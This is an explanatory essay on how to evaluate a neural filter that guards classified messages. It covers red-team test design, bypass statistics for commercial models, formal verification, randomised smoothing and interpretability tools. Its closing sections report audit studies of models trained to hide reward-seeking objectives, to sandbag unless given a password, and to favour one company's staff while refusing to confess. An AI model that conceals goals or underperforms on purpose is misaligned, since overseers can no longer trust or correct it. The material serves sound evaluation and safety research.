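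Retraining the filter may open new gaps, unlike adding a conventional rule that can only withhold messages. The retrained filter may release far fewer secrets overall but still release some that the old version would have stopped. Retesting it on the reported message cannot show which secrets those are.

Anthropic made such a repair in June 2026, after Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a retrained filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because weaker models could do the same work. The few answers that still get through may lack the detail an attacker needs.

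A remaining failure rate of that size is more serious for a release filter, because one message may contain the whole secret. If a technique still worked on 1% of independent attempts after the filter was repaired, a sender would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 tries. If senders were stopped each week after three withheld messages, the chance over four weeks would be about 11%.

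OpenAI follows a similar routine of reproducing, mitigating and retesting reported bypasses, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The card also shows how unrelated behaviour can shift between versions. On difficult prompts about gore, the share of acceptable answers fell from 80% for GPT-5.5 to 71% for the largest GPT-5.6 model, while results in most other categories changed little. The two models differ in too many ways to trace the fall to any particular change. In conventional code, a programmer could undo the changes one at a time to find the cause.

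A retest is also worth little unless it covers the version that goes into service. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after UK AISI's six-hour bypass of GPT-5.5, but the institute could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem.

The Orange Book's pass mark of no design flaws and only a few correctable implementation flaws is hard to apply to a neural filter. Nobody can confirm that retraining has corrected a flaw without adding others. A strict evaluator could therefore reasonably class every bypass of the model as a design flaw, and the filter would then fail after a single bypass.

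### A procedure for the example filter

The organisation could use two teams of five that do not share their findings. Each team should include cleared staff who know the organisation's work and outside specialists in attacking language models. The developers should neither choose nor pay the team members. A public contest would attract more talent, but a filter trained on secret messages cannot leave the protected network. The developers could instead train a second filter in the same way on invented messages and let the public attack it. Any attack that worked on the second filter would be worth trying on the real one, but finding no successful attacks would be only weak evidence about the real filter.

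Each tester receives invented secrets that the classification guide covers. A tester succeeds if the guard releases a message from which a trained reader can recover one of the secrets without a prearranged code. The test excludes prearranged codes because two people can agree that "happy birthday" means "the ship sails on Friday", and neither a filter nor a human reviewer could detect that.

In the first stage, testers have 20 working days and the access described in the specimen claim. A single successful attack refutes the claim. In the second stage, they also get unlimited attempts, the filter's scores and its weights, which partly makes up for the years a real attacker might have. If they succeed, they try to repeat the attack with an insider's access, and evaluators grade whatever the testers find.

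The organisation must fix the amount of testing before it starts. It may be tempted to stop once the testers have gone, say, 100 hours without a success. But if failures arrive at random at a constant rate *λ* per hour, the average wait for a clean run of *a* hours is

(e^(*λa*) − 1) ÷ *λ*.

If a filter fails once every 50 hours on average, testers who continue until they get 100 hours in a row without a failure can expect to finish after about 320 hours, even if the filter has not improved. They should instead test a frozen version for a fixed number of hours, and restart the count from zero if the developers retrain the filter.

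Effort should be recorded with the same care. Dziemian and colleagues counted an attempt each time a participant tried an attack, and a submission each time the participant asked for a judgement on it. Their 8,648 successes are 3.2% of the attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions, so a success rate can mislead if the report does not say which count it uses. The hours spent on testing are hard to reconstruct afterwards. *Constitutional Classifiers* gives an estimate of 4,720 hours, based on usage logs and checked against a survey of testers, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

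The guard should automatically log every attempt, along with the tester, the time, the filter's score and the hash of the evaluated configuration. Patel recommends filing test evidence in folders that mirror the structure of the final report, and warns that changing the build partway through can invalidate weeks of records.

When a tester succeeds, the organisation can take these steps:

1. Replay the message to confirm the result. With exact replay, this takes one run. The commercial models were less consistent, and many successful attacks in the 2026 contest did not work reliably when the researchers reran them on the same model.
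2. Grade the failure. Anthropic has proposed scoring bypasses by what the attacker gains, how widely the method works, how easily someone can use it and how easily they can find it. For the filter, the gain would be the sensitivity of the secret.
3. Add a conventional rule that withholds such messages, if one can describe them.
4. Have the testers write variants of the message, and give the developers only half of them.
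5. After any retraining, test the other half. If the new version stops nearly all the variants the developers saw but far fewer of the rest, it has learned the examples without learning to recognise the weakness.

New attacks may appear while the evaluators write their report. The Swedish scheme calls for a new search of public vulnerability databases if 30 days or more have passed since the last one. The organisation could also search for published bypasses of similar models, and it needs a way for honest staff to report gaps they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that researchers who find bypasses in commercial models have no safe and reliable way to tell the companies.

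### Time to the next failure as a measure of strength

If testers take longer to find each new failure, the filter may be getting stronger. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the time UK AISI needed to break the safeguards on some commercial models had risen from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months. But the institute still broke every system it tested, and the times depended heavily on the request. A bypass took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A release filter could be equally uneven, so the testers should measure the time separately for each sensitive subject.

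FAR.AI estimated that an attacker using its toolkit would need to spend $58 to find a universal bypass of Grok 4.5, and more than $14,000 to find one for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists. These estimates rank the models under identical attacks, but they don't show how much a bypass would cost an attacker with better tools.

A lengthening gap between failures is also weaker evidence than it looks. Imagine that testers work for 450 hours and find six failures, at hours 20, 50, 90, 150, 240 and 380, with the developers repairing each one. The gaps grow steadily from 20 hours to 140. If the repairs had achieved nothing, the failures would fall at random across the 450 hours, at an average of hour 225. The actual average is hour 155. A standard test for trends (the Laplace test) compares the difference with its expected random variation:

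(155 − 225) ÷ (450 ÷ √(12 × 6)) ≈ −1.32.

A result this low or lower would occur by chance about 9% of the time, so even this apparently clear improvement doesn't meet the usual 5% standard. The calculation also assumes that every hour of testing is equally productive. The filter will look stronger than it is if testers get tired, and weaker if they learn as they go.

In the 2026 contest, successes against every model rose roughly in proportion to attempts. If participants had been using up a small stock of weaknesses, successes should have become rarer. But the researchers removed only exact duplicates, so many of the later successes may have been variants of earlier ones. Time to failure is most useful for comparing two versions of a filter, using equally skilled teams that have the same hours and tools and have not seen either version.

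### What a clean result supports

The specimen claim says that a skilled tester gets nothing out in 20 working days. If *n* testers each try for 20 days and all fail, the highest share of such testers who could succeed, with 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Testers, all unsuccessful | Share of similar testers who might still succeed |
|---|---|
| 3 | Up to 63% |
| 10 | Up to 26% |
| 59 | Up to 5% |

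A team of the size the Orange Book required could fail completely against a filter that most comparable testers would beat. Testing with 59 people would take about five person-years, a quarter of the effort spent on the seL4 proof. Any limit on attackers' success rate inferred from such tests assumes that the testers work independently and resemble potential attackers. If only one skilled person in 100 can find a way through, a team of ten skilled people has a 10% chance of including one, while a contest with 464 has a 99% chance.

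Red-teaming can find failures that random samples miss. A tester who has seen a similar weakness elsewhere may quickly try a phrase that a sample would almost never include. Confirming a success requires no statistical assumptions, because anyone can replay the message and see the filter release it. Conventional certification has missed exploitable weaknesses, and Patel cites a certified PIN-entry device that attackers defeated with a paperclip.

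A clean red-teaming result may reflect weak testers as easily as a strong filter. To measure the testers, the organisation can give them an older version of the filter with ten known bypasses and count how many they find. If they find only two, their clean result on the new version is little evidence that it is secure. A good score shows less about their ability to find harder bypasses, because somebody has already found these ten.

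Another reply is to compare what the two teams found. If one finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and six are the same, a simple estimate of the total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. The teams have found 16 between them, which leaves about four undiscovered. This estimate is probably too low, since both teams tend to find the easy weaknesses first. The teams must also decide when two messages exploit the same weakness, and in a learned boundary there may be no clear answer.

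Red-teaming can supply evidence for the old requirement that testers find the system resistant to penetration, but only by attackers up to a stated grade. B3 also requires reasonable confidence that few flaws remain, which red-teaming does not provide. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust against bypasses.

The accrediting official should put an expiry date on a clean red-team result. The result can go out of date even if the filter doesn't change, because somebody may invent a better attack, as UK AISI did against Anthropic's filters. A proof about unchanged code, by contrast, remains valid as long as its assumptions hold.

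## Proving properties of the network itself

Tests and attacks cover only the messages somebody tries, while a proof can cover every message in a set. Class A1 of the Orange Book requires proof. A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so researchers can prove statements about it, and they have built programs called verifiers to do so.

A verifier starts with a network *f*, a set *X* of inputs and a condition *C* on the output. It tries to prove that

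for every *x* in *X*, *f*(*x*) satisfies *C*.

A neural network verifier either proves that a condition *C* holds for every input in a set *X*, finds an input in *X* that breaks the condition, or stops without an answer. In a typical problem, *X* contains every image that differs only slightly from a particular photograph of a stop sign, and *C* is that the network still recognises a stop sign.

### Bounds on a tiny network

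The simplest method tracks the range of values that each part of the network can take. Consider a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

ReLU is a common neural network function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. Suppose *y* is a release score, the guard releases anything that scores above 1.5, and the developers want to prove that no input can exceed that threshold.

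| Quantity | Range from interval bounds | True range |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| *h*₁ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| *h*₂ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| *y* | −1 to 2 | 0 to 1 |

The upper bound on *y* combines the largest *h*₁ with the smallest *h*₂, which can't occur together. When *h*₁ is 2, both inputs are 1, so *h*₂ is also 1. Interval bounds don't account for this connection, so they can't prove that *y* stays below 1.5, although it does. The bounds can be too loose, but they never prove a false property.

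The error grows with depth. If a second copy of the network takes *y* as both of its inputs, the interval bounds on its output are −3 to 4. A third copy gives −7 to 8. After ten copies the range is 2,047 wide, although the true output still lies between 0 and 1. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, says that methods in this family can make "stupid mistakes" but work well in practice.

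Better verifiers keep track of formulas as well as ranges, and split the problem into cases. If *x*₁ + *x*₂ is at most 1, then *h*₂ is 0 and *y* equals *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is at most 1. If the sum is more than 1, then *y* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) = 1. In both cases *y* is below 1.5, which completes the proof. But every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative doubles the number of cases, and 300 of them give about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers can handle such networks only because rough bounds settle most of the cases in large groups.

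### What verifiers can handle

Researchers compare their verifiers every year in an international competition. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the main track had 3,373 problems. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

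The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million weights. The problems for it ranged from changing a single pixel to changing the whole image slightly. Many of the other networks were tiny. For example, 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions had about 13,000 weights and five inputs each. Smaller networks allow broader properties, which can cover whole ranges of flight conditions instead of only inputs close to one example. Other problems were to determine whether a controller keeps a drone stable, or whether a network's estimate always rises when its input does.

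Language models are transformers, a type of network that repeatedly computes which parts of its input to combine. Transformers are harder to verify. The competition's dedicated benchmark included two, which their designers had simplified and which had fewer than 80,000 weights each. A language model with eight billion weights has about 100,000 times as many.

One benchmark, safeNLP, involves text. Its designers suggest that verified models could serve as filters for larger language systems, so it is the closest benchmark to the example filter. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 weights sorts the sentences into two classes. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The verifier's task is to prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. The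 proof does not cover the language model, which may place a new rewording outside the box, where the guarantee does not apply.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Three of the 13 programs returned more than 50 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner returned one. Two researchers had Anthropic's Claude write the second-placed program over two months. The organisers eventually want verifiers to produce proofs that a small independent checker could confirm. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs on rounded numbers, so a proof with a very narrow margin may not hold when the network runs.

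### Randomised smoothing

Another approach, *randomised smoothing*, treats the network as a black box, so the network's size hardly matters. Software makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on every copy and returns the most common answer. If nearly all the copies get the same answer, a small change to the input cannot change the most common answer.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how large a change the majority can withstand. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise, *p*_A the probability of the most common answer and *p*_B the probability of the runner-up. The answer stays the same for every change smaller than

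*R* = (*σ*/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares. If 99% of noisy copies get one answer and 1% get the other, *R* is 2.33*σ*. At 60% and 40%, it is only 0.25*σ*.

The formula is a theorem, but nobody can calculate *p*_A exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies and used a cautious lower limit, which left at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. If the example filter certified all 2,000 messages a day, an average of up to two certificates a day could be wrong. Each certificate would take nearly three hours at a tenth of a second per run, so the developers would probably certify only test messages.

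On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the method correctly classified 49% of images with a guarantee at a radius of 0.5, and 12% at a radius of 3. A radius of 1 covers changing one pixel completely or 1,000 pixels very slightly. Larger guarantees need more noise, which makes the classifier less accurate.

### Guarantees for text

Nobody can add a little noise to the word "tanker", so for text the software deletes words at random instead. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, use this method to guarantee a classifier's answer against a limited number of inserted, deleted or replaced tokens. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives the bound for a fixed deletion rate. If the software deletes each token with probability *q*, and a share *p* of the shortened copies get the answer "withhold", then after any *r* edits that share is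 at least

*p* − 1 + *q*^*r*.

When the edits replace words, the reason is that the software deletes all *r* replaced words with probability *q*^*r*, leaving the same text it would have left without the edits.

Suppose the software deletes 90% of the words and 99% of the shortened copies get "withhold". After six edits, the share of copies that get "withhold" is at least 0.99 − 1 + 0.53 = 0.52, so "withhold" keeps its majority, but after seven edits it could lose it. This guarantee requires the filter to recognise a secret in a 100-word message from about ten surviving words. If the software deleted only half the words, the bound would not guarantee a majority after even one edit.

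Huang and colleagues adjust the deletion rate to the length of the text, and report that this increases the typical number of texts a guarantee covers by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a 100-word message and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, an increase of 30 orders of magnitude means that the guarantee covers only five or six more replaced words, because each further word an attacker may replace multiplies the number of possible texts by several hundred thousand.

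Other guarantees cover different sets of changes. *CluCERT* (2025) keeps a random selection of words and assumes a limit on how many words the attacker may replace. *S-GBT* (2026) covers every combination of replacements from a list of synonyms for each word. A 20-word message with eight synonyms per word has 9²⁰ versions, or about 10¹⁹, but they all have the same number of words in the same order.

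*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied bounds directly to a language model, GPT-2, which was released in 2019 and has 124 million weights. For 20 of 50 inputs, it certified that small changes to the numbers representing the words would not alter the model's choice of next word. The changes were only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different word, so the guarantee did not cover replacing even one word. The guarantee also relied partly on a sampled estimate of the error, with a safety margin.

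A paraphrase can fall outside all these sets. "The tanker arrives on Thursday" and "Fuel comes alongside one day after Wednesday" share no words and are seven edits apart. A guarantee wide enough to cover both would also cover every other five-word sentence, including "The canteen closes at noon". "The tanker arrived on Thursday" is only one edit from the original but may be harmless. The number of edits is therefore a poor measure of whether two messages reveal the same thing, and a filter that withholds everything within six edits of a secret will also withhold many harmless messages.

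### Compact proofs

All these guarantees cover inputs near particular ones. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, wanted to prove how accurate a model is over all its inputs. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. On average, the models were right 99.92% of the time.

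Gross and colleagues first worked out how the models did this. A transformer's *attention* determines how much weight it gives each item it reads. These models gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, then copied the number that received the most. The researchers turned this account into proofs.

Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy but requires a very long calculation. A shorter proof uses the model's structure to show that a model that is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers, must also be right on the more varied sequences made from those numbers. Still shorter proofs replace parts of the model with the simple rule that attention rises with the size of the number, and assume the worst case for whatever the rule leaves out.

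| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention rule | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one technique for tightening the bounds | About 2 million | 34.9% |

Shorter proofs gave weaker bounds. Among proofs of similar length, the bounds were tighter for models that followed the rule more closely. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) found the same pattern in networks trained on a task from abstract algebra, where a more complete explanation allowed shorter proofs of tighter bounds.

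The main obstacle is the part of the model that the explanation leaves out. The omitted pieces are small and look like noise, and in practice they mostly cancel. A proof can't rely on this cancellation without justifying it, so it must cover the worst case, in which they all add up. In one case, the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. The same problem arose in the two-input network, where the interval method combined values that never occur together.

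Such losses would be serious for a release filter. Even with a proof that the example filter stops 95.3% of secrets, the filter would still allow 685 wrongful releases a year.

Later work has reached larger models, but only by proving less about them. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to build a proof from a crosscoder (a tool that breaks a network's activity into simpler features) instead of writing it by hand. On a 33-million-weight language model that writes children's stories, the method gave a meaningful bound for a single layer but not for the whole model.

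*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) studies a model the size of GPT-2 on a narrow task, choosing between a single and a double closing quotation mark. Somani removed one kind of operation from the model, replaced some of its attention with short programs and isolated a small circuit that does the task. An automated checker proved in about a minute that the circuit chooses correctly on 1,280 fixed prompts. The proof does not cover the original model or any other prompts, and Somani recorded a counterexample from outside the set. A circuit for a similar task with brackets was harder to isolate and was exact only when it kept all 144 of the model's attention units.

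### Why robustness is not the release policy

For a release filter, the condition *C* is "withhold", and the set *X* should contain every message that must not be released. *X* is hard to specify because nobody can write "contains classified information" as a formula over words. Guarantees for text therefore replace *X* with a set that a formula can describe, such as all texts within six edits of a known secret.

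This replacement leaves out most of the messages that matter. Suppose the developers certified the network on all 43,700 secrets in the large test set and on every version of them with up to six words replaced. If every message had 100 words, the certificates would cover fewer than 10³⁸ of the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible texts. The rest include messages about next year's operations, which may not resemble any message in the archive.

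A robustness certificate also does not show that the filter's decision is right. If the filter wrongly releases a message, a certificate for that message proves that the filter will release all the near copies too.

Compact proofs are not limited to known examples, but they require a formula for the right answer and a description of the traffic. Both are available when the task is to find the largest of four numbers and all inputs are equally likely. Neither is available for detecting secrets in ordinary messages, and faster verifiers or better explanations would not provide them, so the A1 requirement remains unmet for the release decision.

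### Partial properties that can be proved

Defenders of verification can reply that a proof need not cover the whole policy to be useful. Some necessary conditions are easy to write down. One is that listed terms always cause withholding:

for every message *x* that contains a listed term, *F*(*x*) = withhold.

Another is that adding a warning mark, such as "NOT FOR RELEASE", never makes release more likely. If *s*(*x*) is the release score and *x*⁺ is the same message with the mark added, then

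for every *x*, *s*(*x*⁺) ≤ *s*(*x*).

Neither formula needs a definition of a secret, and a filter that broke either would be clearly defective. Verifiers already handle properties of both kinds. The aerospace company Collins contributed networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last. Some of the properties to be proved are "if-then" rules about the permitted output, and others require the prediction to move in the right direction when an input changes. But these networks have at most 262,000 weights and a fixed number of inputs. Nothing in the competition comes close to proving such a rule for a large language model on every message of up to 1,000 words.

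Fortunately, the developers can usually get the same guarantee from ordinary code around the model. For the warning mark, the code can run the model twice, with and without the mark, and use the lower score. If *m* is the model's own score, then

*s*(*x*⁺) = min(*m*(*x*), *m*(*x*⁺)) ≤ *m*(*x*) = *s*(*x*).

This one-line proof holds for any model at all. The table gives other properties that code can guarantee.

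| Property | Code that guarantees it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A listed term always causes withholding | Search for the terms, as the Message Flow Modulator did | Some harmless messages contain listed terms |
| Adding the warning mark never makes release more likely | Score the message with and without the mark and use the lower score | A second run for marked messages |
| Capital letters and extra spaces never change the decision | Convert every message to a standard form before the model reads it | The model loses any meaning they carried |
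| Swapping words within a listed group of synonyms never changes the decision | Replace every word in the group with the same word | The model loses differences in meaning within the group |
| Adding sentences never turns "withhold" into "release" | Score each sentence separately and release only if all of them pass | The model misses secrets spread over several sentences, and can't use context that makes a sentence harmless |

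The last property would stop a sender from hiding a secret among pages of harmless text. Sentence scores are probably inadequate as the only check, though, because the fuel message may reveal the ship's position only when a reader combines two sentences. The developers could also require the whole message to pass, but the guarantee would then cover only messages in which at least one sentence fails by itself.

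Proving properties of the network itself is more useful when a small network makes the final decision. Suppose the language model rates each message from 0 to 1 on ten subjects, such as ship movements and fuel stocks, and a network with a few thousand weights combines the ratings into a decision. That network is about the size of the collision-avoidance networks, so a verifier may be able to prove that raising any rating never turns "withhold" into "release", whatever the other nine ratings are. The proof would not show that the ratings are right, so the small network could satisfy the proved property and still release the secret if the language model rated the fuel message 0 for ship movements.

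Code has an advantage when the model changes, even for properties that a verifier can prove. The developers must run the verifier again after retraining, and the verification may fail. The proof about the warning mark does not depend on the weights, so it remains valid for every later version of the model.

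## What interpretability can show

Class B3 of the Orange Book requires people to understand how the trusted code works. Tests and attacks show only what the filter does, and a proof about its outputs doesn't explain how the filter produces them. Interpretability is the study of the calculations inside a trained network, so it comes closest to the analysis B3 requires.

Interpretability might settle what the example filter's decisions depend on. Suppose most of the secrets in the training archive came from operations staff, whose messages open with a routing line and use clipped phrases. The filter could learn to withhold anything with a routing line. It would do well on test messages from the same archive but release a chatty, unmarked paragraph about sensitive fuel deliveries. The developers need to know whether the filter reacts to the sensitive fact or to a marking or style that usually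 goes with it.

To answer a message, a language model calculates long lists of numbers called activations. Each layer of the network produces one list for every token. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these lists represent.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations instead of text. To build one, the developers run the filter on messages that reveal a ship's position and on others that don't, and record the activations **a** at the last token of each. They then choose weights **w** and a constant *b* so that

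P(reveals a position) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(**w**·**a** + *b*))

is high for the first group and low for the second. If the probe also works on new messages, the activations contain something that separates the two groups.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the information may be present in the activations without affecting the decision, and the probe may have learned to detect the routing line. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found the second problem in probes meant to detect malicious requests. In one set of tests, the probes were right on over 99% of the requests in each of four collections, but on only 18% to 37% of cleaned versions of the same requests. The probes had mainly learned the phrasing of instructions and certain trigger words.

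The developers can separate the fact from the marking by writing messages with every combination of the two. Suppose the filter gives these results:

| | With the routing line | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals a ship's position | 98% withheld | 41% withheld |
| Reveals nothing sensitive | 87% withheld | 3% withheld |

Adding the routing line to a harmless message raises the filter's withholding rate by 84 percentage points, while adding a ship's position to an unmarked message raises it by only 38. The filter relies mostly on the routing line, and it releases 59% of the unmarked secrets.

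But this experiment uses only the filter's answers, so anyone who suspected the routing line could have run it without looking inside the model. Interpretability adds something only if it finds cues nobody had suspected.

### Learned features

A single number in an activation list rarely has a clear meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

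**a** ≈ **c** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …

Each **d** is a fixed pattern of activity, called a feature, and **c** is a constant. For any one token, nearly all the strengths *f* are zero. People or another language model label each feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest. It is reassuring if the strongest features on withheld messages have labels like "fuel quantities", but a label like "routing line in a military message" would be a warning, even if nobody had thought to test for it.

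If features captured the concepts that a model uses, a probe built on them should beat one built on raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they picked the best of several ordinary methods on one set of data and measured its performance on another. When they added feature-based probes to the candidates, those probes were picked on 14 tasks, but the chosen methods' average performance on the second set fell slightly.

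The researchers also tested training with few examples, with one class much rarer than the other, and with wrong labels, all conditions that the filter's developers would face. Features brought no meaningful improvement in any of them. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example in language, simple probes on raw activations generally did better.

Features at least have labels. In a probe for the phrase "living room", one feature responded to living rooms and another to scientific equipment. Keeping only the most relevant feature slightly improved the probe's performance on unfamiliar data. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods could also expose misleading cues and labelling errors, so the filter's developers should try simple methods first.

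### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing follows a calculation from the words of a message, through the features in successive layers, to the answer. It produces a diagram of how strongly each feature raises or lowers others. Analysts check the diagram by changing a feature while the model runs and seeing whether the answer changes as predicted.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary investigation of this kind. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a two-choice test. When the researchers added a statement of harmful intent to each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They found that harm-detection features interacted with a refusal feature and reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

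An analyst could do the same with the filter by suppressing the routing-line feature. If the filter then released many messages it had withheld, and suppressing the fuel features made little difference, the analyst would have found that the filter based its decisions on the wrong feature. The explanation would probably be incomplete, as it was for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which still got about nine questions wrong after the intervention.

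### Activations turned into text

A newer tool describes activations in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the model under study to turn a list of activations into a short text, and a second copy to reconstruct the list from that text alone. During training, a text scores higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original list.

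The tool helped researchers discover that a large commercial model was basing its behaviour on the wrong things. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The texts suggested that the model was treating small, misleading cues as signs that the user's first language was not English. One question mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed the word to "champagne". They traced the problem to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

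The researchers also tested whether the texts describe something that affects the output. Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the text at that point mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations as it ran. The couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit" about half the time.

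### Completeness, error and repeatability

To accept interpretability results as analysis in the Orange Book's sense, an evaluator would need an explanation of the model that covers everything affecting the release decision. The evaluator would also need to know how often its claims are wrong, and whether a second team studying the same weights would reach the same explanation.

Completeness is the furthest from being met. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how much of the activations their texts capture:

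share explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ variance of the activations).

The texts from their tools capture 60% to 80% of the variation in the one layer they describe, leaving 20% to 40% unexplained. Dictionaries of features also have gaps, and nobody can predict where they will be. The same kind of unexplained remainder weakened the compact proofs of small models.

Even a much higher score would not be enough because, like the miss rate, it is an average. A tool could score 0.999 and entirely miss a feature that is active on only one token in a billion but makes the filter release a message.

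Reading all of the tool's output is also impractical, because the tool writes hundreds of tokens about each activation list. If it wrote 300 tokens per list, a 100-word message of about 130 tokens would produce 39,000 tokens of explanation, or roughly 30,000 words, for one layer.

The error rate is hard to measure because nobody has an independent record of what a model's activations represent. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) warns that its text descriptions of activations can be wrong and sometimes include invented details. In the rabbit example, one description quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. General themes are more reliable than details, and a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens. Evaluators can partly measure reliability by changing the activations and testing analysts' predictions of the effect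 on the filter. If 50 of 100 predictions are correct, the success rate for those tests is 50%.

Other teams can repeat some interpretability work. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, attempts this on a mechanism researchers already understood. A filter that reads free text has no known mechanism to check the results against. Two teams could also train different dictionaries on the same filter and get different features, so an evaluator should require their predictions about the filter's behaviour to agree, rather than their feature labels.

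### Blind audits

A blind audit measures what these tools achieve in practice. One group trains a model to have a hidden property, and another has to find it without knowing what it is. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from its training process in unintended ways, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

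The objective produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and the auditors had to find the one motive behind them. Anthropic later gave AI agents the same task. It reports that earlier interpretability tools had worked by helping auditors trace the habits to the training data. Without that data, agents using the new text explanations succeeded 12–15% of the time, and agents with other tools less than 3%. Evaluating the filter is closer to working without the data, because the filter's weights would probably come from a supplier that does not share all its training data.

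Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, and then trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses described the behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the target model. It used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue.

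On the easiest group of models, tools that read or changed activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest group, the average over all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. One reason was that the agent often failed to use good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, learned features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions.

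Learned features did help in some cases. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the agent found this bias in one of 16 attempts by conversation, but in eight of 16 with learned features. Even with learned features, two identical audits of the same model would often reach different results. Two tools that don't use activations found the bias in 15 of 16 attempts.

One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally, which was the behaviour most like a trigger in a release filter. No tool that used activations helped to find this behaviour. On two versions of the model, the agent found it in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts by having the model write the user's side of a conversation, because many of the users the model invented claimed to work for Anthropic. The organisation should therefore let auditors generate free text with the filter's model,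 even if the guard uses only the model's scores for "release" and "withhold".

Every model in these tests had something to find, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also included harmless decoys. One team trained five models. Two deliberately underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless but had distracting behaviors. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the underperforming models using transcripts, prompts and probes. They found one, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three harmless models.

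Probes detected one of the underperforming models across many tasks, but distracting habits such as double negatives also triggered them. The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. Training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in the underperforming models. It sometimes improved the harmless ones too, so the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly.

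| Audit | Auditors | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Four teams of people | Find one model's hidden objective | Three teams succeeded |
| Anthropic | AI agents | Find it without the training data | 12–15% with text explanations; under 3% with other tools |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | An AI agent | Identify the hidden behaviours of 56 models | 35.5% by conversation; 58.0% with the best tool |
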